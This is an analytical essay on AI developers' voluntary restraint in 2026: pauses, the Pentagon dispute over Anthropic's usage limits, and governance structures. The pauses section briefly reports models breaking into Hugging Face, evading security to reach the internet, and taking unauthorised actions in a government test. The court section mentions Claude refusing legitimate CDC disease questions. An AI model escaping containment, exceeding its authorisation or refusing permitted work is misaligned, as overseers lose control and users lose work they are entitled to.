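In November an outside estimate came close to the second branch of Anthropic's threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Tech Trenches gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. METR's figure does not establish that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because progress on well-specified tasks is narrower than progress in AI generally. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Even if it decided that it had, the promise to delay would apply only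 if it was also clearly ahead or if all its competitors were careful.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

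OpenAI's promise to join a leading rival complements Anthropic's promise to delay when it is far ahead. If every developer kept both promises, the laggards would join the leader, and the leader, with no close rivals, could take its time over safety. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close to AGI. If OpenAI puts a rival's chance of success within two years at 45 per cent and an outside expert puts it at 60, OpenAI can go on competing, and the expert cannot prove that it has broken its word. In Weingast's terms, the Charter does not set a limit whose breach everyone would recognise.

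Keeping the promise would also demand far more of OpenAI than a short pause would, because it would have to give up the race to a rival just when the prize seemed near. In the model of penalties, g is then enormous and L is small, since outsiders cannot agree that a breach has occurred. A developer can therefore leave such a clause in place indefinitely without ever deciding that it applies.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

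Like the escalator clauses in the naval treaties, this clause lets the least careful party influence everyone else's standard. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a careless rival's block 60 per cent. OpenAI could weaken its filters to block only 65 per cent and they would still be stronger than the rival's. The remaining protection would be the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. It could argue that a weaker filter adds little risk if criminals can already use the rival's system. The duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful part of the clause, because journalists and governments could at least see when OpenAI had used it.

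### Scores for the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated material.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) broke each commitment into specific criteria and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score for that commitment was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

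These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that says nothing about it gets zero. Companies also have good reasons to say little about security. A low score could therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing how. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make public commitments also publish how they meet them.

None of the eight commitments involved slowing down, and many covered things that large developers were already doing or had commercial reasons to do. As with shallow treaties, even perfect scores would therefore be weak evidence that the companies would keep a harder promise, such as one to slow down.

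### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 developers did hold back, several times, while competing hard.

| What the developer held back | For how long | Whether it followed an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: public release of Mythos, from February | About four months | No. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release. |
| OpenAI: some training, August | Two weeks | Yes. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. |
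| Anthropic: training of some unreleased models, summer | Several weeks | Yes. In one of two incidents, a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. |
| OpenAI: training of its most powerful models, September | Open-ended | Yes. A model had evaded security measures and reached the internet. |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Open-ended | No single incident. Its researchers had raised safety concerns. |
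| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, from November | At least six weeks | No, according to Amodei. |

Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, describes the two summer pauses. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the reason for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) describes the incident behind OpenAI's September pause.

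Three of the six cases followed a specific security failure, which gave the developer its own reasons to stop. A company whose models break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. Members of Responsible Care similarly reduced accidents, which were bad for the companies themselves, but not routine emissions. A pause after a break-in is therefore weak evidence that a developer would hold back if only outsiders would benefit.

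The pauses still took staff away from product work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees that September, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the engineers made up nearly 3 per cent of its staff. Axios also noted that both companies were slowing or pausing parts of their work and that neither was stopping.

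The two withheld releases are better evidence of restraint, since each company had a product it could have sold. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by withholding Mythos. But withholding a release does not necessarily slow development, because the developer can still use the model internally. If METR is right that AI produced most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, internal use matters most for the race.

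Managers made these decisions in response to what their models had done or might do, and none simply carried out the company's earlier promise to pause. The decisions show that developers can slow down while rivals are close, but they provide little evidence about whether a promise would make developers do so when they would rather continue.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. He said the company would use the time to strengthen security and work on alignment (getting a model to act in line with human values and intentions). According to WPXI, he also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

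Amodei presented the decision as proactive and said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, but the year's incidents had influenced his thinking. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He urged every leading developer to act as if that attack had happened to them.

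Investors had heard about a delay, apparently the same one, a month earlier. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company did so to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, and the filing listed training delays among the risks to its revenue and competitive position. Guarding trade secrets protects the developer as well as the public, so part of this delay might have made commercial sense without any concern for safety.

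As Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Nobody outside will see when pretraining begins, either. The blog concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and so accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. But the delay held nothing back if a new data centre was going to be late anyway, or if the chips were needed for other work until January. The prospectus reportedly described a decision to improve security, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

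Anthropic also decides when the delay ends. In June, in a post quoted by The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, the company said that a credible industry-wide pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The November delay had no trigger set in advance, and it will end when Anthropic itself is satisfied. Embedded evaluators, outside experts whom the company has begun to give employee-like access, might eventually be able to check such a delay. The company's formal governance offers less of a check. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders together hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

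Whether a six-week delay is too short depends on what it is compared with. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay could also affect sales, since Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

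The delay looks much smaller as a way of slowing AI. Suppose Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago and the delay halts all progress for six weeks. In the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace. This example overstates the delay's effect, because the company can keep improving existing models and preparing the next one while pretraining is on hold. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November.

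Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence of whether investors regarded the delay as costly. They had already read about the delay in the prospectus, and Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the newly listed shares that day, so funds that track the index had to buy them.

Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly come close to a product launch or financing event, though it admits that it cannot prove anyone timed them. The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems because Anthropic launches products so often. Its September and November releases were 48 days apart. If launches always came at that interval, an announcement on a random date would fall within ten days of one about two times in five, even without counting financing events.

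The second measure announced on 30 November was a waiting period. Lotz explains that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei described the rule as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

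How much this slows the company depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which researchers can keep using in the meantime. If the new model would let them work 10 per cent faster, they could have done those 14 days of research in 14/1.1 = 12.7 days, so the rule delays them by 1.3 days. If it would let them work twice as fast, the rule delays them by 7 days. The rule therefore has little effect while each model is only slightly better than the last, and a larger effect if self-improvement accelerates sharply. That is when the rule would be most useful, but also when Anthropic would have the strongest reason to drop it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

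The promise would also be easy to circumvent. Research into how a model learns can serve both safety and capability, and Anthropic decides how to classify each project. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company has committed to checking the 14-day period or publishing a record of how staff used the new model during it.

### Whether good practice spreads

Amodei argues that rivals copy responsible practices to win recruits. This is part of his broader case for restraint by a single company, which he calls a race to the top. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

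Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it leads the industry, but that leading also speeds the industry up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards AI more capable than any human, and that even the best safety practices are still far from adequate. Since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still exert some of this influence, Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence justifies staying in front. He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices to seem a good fit, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them.

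Some practices have clearly spread. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and GovAI traces parts of the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union to these frameworks. It is less clear whether one company's pause influenced another's in 2026. OpenAI disclosed its summer pause before Anthropic disclosed its own, so Anthropic was not leading in this case, and both companies were reacting to failures of their own systems. When two firms slow down in the same month, one may have influenced the other, or both may have responded to the same danger.

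Recruitment can reward a developer only for what candidates can see. They can read a published policy or use a safety tool, but cannot tell whether a training run started six weeks late. Recruitment should therefore work best at encouraging visible practices that cost little to copy, and worst at encouraging developers to slow down. Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction. Its promise to match a competitor's better protections covers only those it could adopt at similar or lower cost, and does not require it to delay anything.

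Amodei does not rely on example alone to slow the race. In September he said that limiting the speed of progress would require coordination among companies and support from governments, and the only step he committed Anthropic to taking by itself was to admit embedded evaluators. The delay and the 14-day wait went somewhat further. But in the essay announcing them he wrote, as Tech Trenches quotes him, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

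## AI developers' limits on who may use their models and for what

A developer can train at full speed and still restrain itself by refusing some customers or forbidding some uses, such as building weapons or spying on people. These limits on deployment scope bind customers first, but they also bind the developer, which gives up the sales. Competition puts direct pressure on the limits because a refused customer can buy from a rival.

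### Where developers set these limits

Developers limit the use of their models in four main ways. All ordinary customers accept a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. A contract with one customer can add to that list or waive parts of it. The developer can also restrict release by deciding who gets a model or which of its functions they get. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests, usually with separate filters that detect dangerous ones.

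| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer's managers | As fast as they can edit a web page, unless they have promised customers notice |
| Customer contract | The developer and the customer together | Weeks or months of negotiation |
| Restricted release | The developer's managers, sometimes under government orders | Within hours, if the model runs on systems the developer controls |
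| Trained refusals and filters | The developer's engineers | Quickly for filters, but refusals may have to wait for a new version of the model |

A contract protects the customer against new restrictions much better than it protects the public against looser ones. It looks like the hardest of the four to change because one side can't rewrite it alone, but the customer will rarely object when the developer offers to permit more.

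Governments can also narrow or widen a model's deployment. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

A developer loses most of its control when a model runs on the customer's own systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this loss of control with Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security agencies. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. A monitoring program scored requests for risk, but it couldn't block them, and Anthropic couldn't read the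 scores. The court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit".

### Two military bans that companies loosened

OpenAI and Google both once had published rules against military work that were much broader than their present ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No using the service "to harm yourself or others", with developing or using weapons as an example |
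| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, no other technology mainly meant to injure people, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | "Appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

OpenAI edited its usage policy on 10 January 2024, and the journalist Sam Biddle reported the change in The Intercept two days later. The company gave two reasons for the change and did not mention a competitor in either. It said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said the old wording had left it unclear whether the policy allowed national security work that fitted the company's mission, such as the cybersecurity tools OpenAI was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

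OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its limits on use but kept the ban on weapons, which it soon interpreted more generously than a reader might have expected. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American arms maker, to improve systems that defend against drones. OpenAI considered this consistent with its policy because it regarded the work as protecting soldiers.

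Google made its pledge in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The pledge seems to have cost the company potential revenue at first. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required security certifications, which might have kept it out anyway. In 2022, with the pledge still in force, Google won a share of the successor contract.

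When Google dropped the pledge, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. They meant competition between countries, but Google's commercial rivals had also taken on defence work. In the previous three months, Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies, Anthropic had begun supplying Claude to them through the software company Palantir, and OpenAI had partnered with the defence company Anduril. This sequence is consistent with competitive pressure, but also with the simpler explanation that the Pentagon began buying AI in earnest and each company responded to that demand.

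Both companies adopted their limits when they had the least to lose. A chatbot company with no military customers loses no business by banning them. Observers can learn little about whether the ban will hold until a military offers the company a contract.

### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

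In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on its models and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

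Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, the same week Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause training.

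President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. But Hegseth's officials kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is unclear from the public emails whether Anthropic was about to agree to wording that would have weakened its limits or Michael was about to accept those limits.

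The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses Anthropic refused to allow. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. If so, the restrictions didn't block any use the Pentagon wanted, and the dispute was about who decides. But on CNBC in November, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and "battlefield management applications", according to remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two at issue in the negotiations, so he may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary terms, or exaggerating.

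### The constitution that did not apply

In January 2026, Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic's constitution played no part in the dispute. It covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic told Time that models for the military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The limits that mattered in the dispute were in a contract. Abiri concludes that Anthropic's most elaborate ethical commitments did not apply where the ethical stakes were highest.

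Abiri's evidence is slightly weaker than his conclusion. "Wouldn't necessarily" leaves open that military models receive some or most of the same training, and the California court noted that Claude Gov has some of the commercial model's protections. But he is right that an outsider who read the published constitution and assumed it governed Claude's use in a war would have been mistaken.

### Two courts, two views of the limit

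The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures within weeks. On 27 August she permanently blocked the designation, as MeriTalk reported in *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

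The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In April, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court had declined to suspend it, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. In her dissent, quoted in ABC News's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

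Both rulings stood in late November 2026. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the Washington ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

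The two courts also described Anthropic's limits differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon. The majority in Washington wrote that, by Anthropic's own account, "the company encodes restrictions into Claude", and that it might design a future version to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority relied partly on earlier incidents in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which treated some of its questions about disease as dangerous.

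A developer that puts a limit only in the contract may never learn that the customer has broken it. Training the limit into the model makes it work without monitoring, but the customer can then call the model unreliable and, for now, cite an appeals court ruling that supports that view.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's restrictions cost it little money if only the contract is counted. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and Mint reports that Anthropic said in its stock-market prospectus that less than 1 per cent of its revenue came from government agencies.

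The designation put much more revenue at risk, because it affected companies that sold to the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, if the government's measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion, the smallest that fits that phrase, would be twenty times the most the contract could pay in a year.

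Anthropic had a reason to give the court a large figure, since a company seeking an injunction has to show harm. The court suspended the measures after a month, so much of the feared loss may not have happened. In its prospectus, where overstatement and understatement both carry legal risk, Anthropic says only that it "may experience material revenue losses". Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still claims to have lost billions in business. It also reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so investors did not treat the cost of the refusal as crippling.

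The refusal brought Anthropic gains as well as losses. TechCrunch reported at the time that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after the company refused. Anthropic told the court that removing the restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If it had removed them, it would have had to explain itself to the people it recruits by appealing to that purpose.

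The courts disagree about whether Anthropic was harmed by the limit itself or by the publicity around it. Lin pointed out that the same restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and given Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Officials began to speak of a supply-chain risk only after the argument had reached the newspapers. On her account, a company that refused quietly might have lost only a contract. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had never spoken in public, and the Washington majority held that what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that view, any supplier with similar restrictions runs the same risk, even if it keeps quiet about them.

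Publicity angered the administration, but it probably also made it harder for Amodei to back down, because employees, customers and reporters all knew exactly which two uses he had refused. In Weingast's account, citizens could resist a king only when they agreed on what his limits were, and in this case the limits were not in dispute.

### Holding back Mythos and Astra

Restricted release works differently, since the developer is limiting access to something that many customers want and it can relent whenever it likes.

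Anthropic held Mythos back for four months because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 7 April, however, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave a version called Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including its competitors Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA also started using Mythos that spring, while the government was defending its claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from.

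Amodei thinks Anthropic gave up part of its lead, and the company also offered the participants up to $100 million in credits to use the model. Both are imperfect measures of how much Anthropic sacrificed. The credits introduced some of the world's largest companies to an expensive new product, and a developer short of computing power gives up less by restricting a model it could not have served to everyone anyway.

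OpenAI restricted one function of GPT-6 Astra instead of withholding the whole model. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it began releasing Astra more widely, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to relax the restriction in stages through a programme called Daybreak, so the restriction has no fixed length to compare with Mythos's four months.

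Restricting some uses of a model costs a developer much less than withholding it from outsiders. OpenAI could still charge for Astra's other uses, and the customers it disappointed were mostly security specialists, who could apply for access. But clever users may get around the filters and refusals that enforce the restrictions, a risk that withholding the model avoids.

A customer threatened to ruin Anthropic over its military limits. The pressure on these two restrictions came instead from rivals, and it affected when the developer released the model. A developer that is alone in having a dangerous capability can protect the public by holding it back. Once a competitor sells something similar, holding back protects hardly anyone and still loses the developer sales, so such restrictions will probably last about as long as the developer's lead.

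### Which limits held

| Limit | What it covered | How long it lasted | What keeping it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's military ban | All military use | Until January 2024 | Defence contracts, once these were on offer |
| Google's pledge | Weapons and some surveillance | June 2018 to February 2025 | Perhaps a chance at a $10 billion contract |
| Anthropic's two restrictions | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Still in force in November 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million, and by its own account billions more |
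| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | Public access to one model | About four months | Part of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI's hold on Astra's cyber functions | One group of functions | From September 2026 | Sales to some security customers |

Developers dropped their broad military bans, but Anthropic kept its two narrow restrictions. Those restrictions were narrow partly because Anthropic had already given up the others. A company under pressure drops the limits it cares about least, so the ones left will be both narrow and firmly held. We can infer from the survival of these two which uses Anthropic objected to most, but not that a company with less conviction could make a limit last by writing it narrowly.

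Public visibility doesn't explain which commitments survived either, since anyone could read OpenAI's ban and Google's pledge. But both companies changed their text before a particular contract forced them to choose in public, so the public saw no moment of breach. Anthropic, by contrast, had to make its choice by a specific date and hour.

Anthropic seemed to have little to lose by keeping its limit until Hegseth gave it more to lose, and it kept the limit afterwards. The least convincing explanation is therefore that the limit was easy to keep. By the five questions for judging a single case, this is the strongest example among AI developers of a limit that restrained the company that set it. Anthropic gave up a contract it wanted, and a court recorded what it lost by keeping the limit. The case is weak on detection, however, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude,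 so a clean record on surveillance would prove little.

### Whether the uses moved to a rival

A developer can fully keep to its refusal without helping the people it was meant to protect if the customer can turn to another vendor. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work earlier that week, according to Axios. OpenAI's contract also allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says the contract rules out using its system for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The published wording on weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence barring intentional use of its system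 for domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI argued that its terms were stronger than Anthropic's in practice because it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards in place and its staff involved. It also said that the contract fixes the relevant laws as they stood at signing, so the government can't loosen the limits by changing the law. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". His better objection, which he had already made to the Pentagon, is that if existing law permits forms of surveillance that only AI makes practical, a promise to obey that law permits them too.

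Anthropic's limit on two military uses also helped competitors win business for uses the company had never objected to. A partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Replacing Claude took time, however, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove it. When the United States attacked Iran, hours after Trump's order, commanders were still using Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. They were still using it in March because, as Abiri explains, it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. The delay shows that a customer can't always switch suppliers quickly, even after threatening to. These uses didn't necessarily cross Anthropic's two lines, provided that people made the final decisions.

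One developer's refusal may mostly achieve a delay of this kind. Suppose a government wants 100 units a year of an analysis that its supplier refuses to provide. Six months later a rival takes over and provides 90 units a year. Over two years the government gets 135 units instead of 200, a reduction of about a third. Over ten years it gets 855 instead of 1,000, a reduction of about a seventh, and the percentage keeps shrinking over longer periods.

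Google withdrew from Project Maven after its employees protested, and Palantir took over much of the work. Commanders later used Palantir's Maven platform, with Claude as its model, to plan the strikes on Iran.

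## Legal and institutional means of binding AI developers

No rule stopped Palantir from taking over Google's work on Project Maven after Google left, or Google from later dropping its pledge on weapons. For a limit to last after the company that set it stops supporting it, someone outside management has to be able to enforce it. To protect the public, the limit usually has to cover rivals as well. A company's charter can provide for outside enforcement, but only a joint agreement or a law can bind rivals.

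### Constitutions that a company writes for itself

*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who studies constitutional design, argues that Anthropic's constitution for Claude is not really a constitution because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time. The essay compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who favoured religious tolerance and the abolition of torture but left no institution to hold his successors to those values.

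On this view, a real constitution gives outsiders a power that the company cannot take back. The outsider could be a court, a regulator, or, by contract, an independent trust or an insurer with audit rights. As a first step, the essay proposes an external board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to Anthropic's safety evaluations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days, by its own vote or after a petition from employees.

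The essay's model for a contractual enforcer is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The board can overturn Meta's rulings on individual posts, but it can only advise on policy. When Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only criticize the company afterwards for acting hastily. An outside enforcer has only the powers its contract gives it, so a board meant to enforce limits on deployment would need an explicit right to block sales to particular customers or for particular uses.

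### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that Delaware introduced in 2013. The charter of such a company names a public benefit, which directors must balance against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sacrifice returns for a mission can lose in court, as Craigslist's founders did in 2010 after they tried to keep eBay from commercialising their site.

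The form therefore permits directors to give up revenue, but it hardly obliges them to. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay by a venture capital fund, explains that a court will check whether directors considered the public benefit, not whether they gave it enough weight. Only stockholders who own at least 2 per cent of the company, or shares worth at least $2 million if it is listed, can sue, and they can win an order to change course but no money. A simple majority of stockholders can also drop the status. Elon Musk's xAI adopted it in 2023 and had dropped it by May 2024. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes the main weakness, which is that the form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

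Vague missions make enforcement even harder. Vital Farms, a publicly traded company, includes "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits, a goal too vague for a court to find that the company had failed. Variant recommends a mission that a court can check, such as a promise to release frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. It also recommends a higher voting threshold for changing the mission. In a 2024 study by Jens Dammann, only four of nineteen publicly traded public benefit corporations had one.

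A higher voting threshold can fail too. The Trade Desk, an advertising company, needed two-thirds of its votes to change certain parts of its charter, but a Delaware court let it reincorporate in Nevada on a simple majority because the clause didn't mention reincorporation. Companies escaped New York's limits the same way in the 1890s, by moving to New Jersey.

### Anthropic's trust and the stock-market listing

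Anthropic added another body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents as its main innovation. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its November listing, a special share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board's authorised members. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can choose directors who would. It also appears to have no right to block a model's release.

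A trust can be entitled to fill most of a board's seats without having chosen most of the directors who vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in October Anthropic's trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats but had left one vacant. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

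The listing changed who holds power over the company:

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| **Founders' votes** | No extra voting power | 50.1 per cent on general stockholder matters |
| **Who can sue over the balance between profit and mission** | Holders of 2 per cent of the shares | Holders of shares worth $2 million |
| **Who can override the trust** | A supermajority of stockholders, at a threshold Anthropic never published | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

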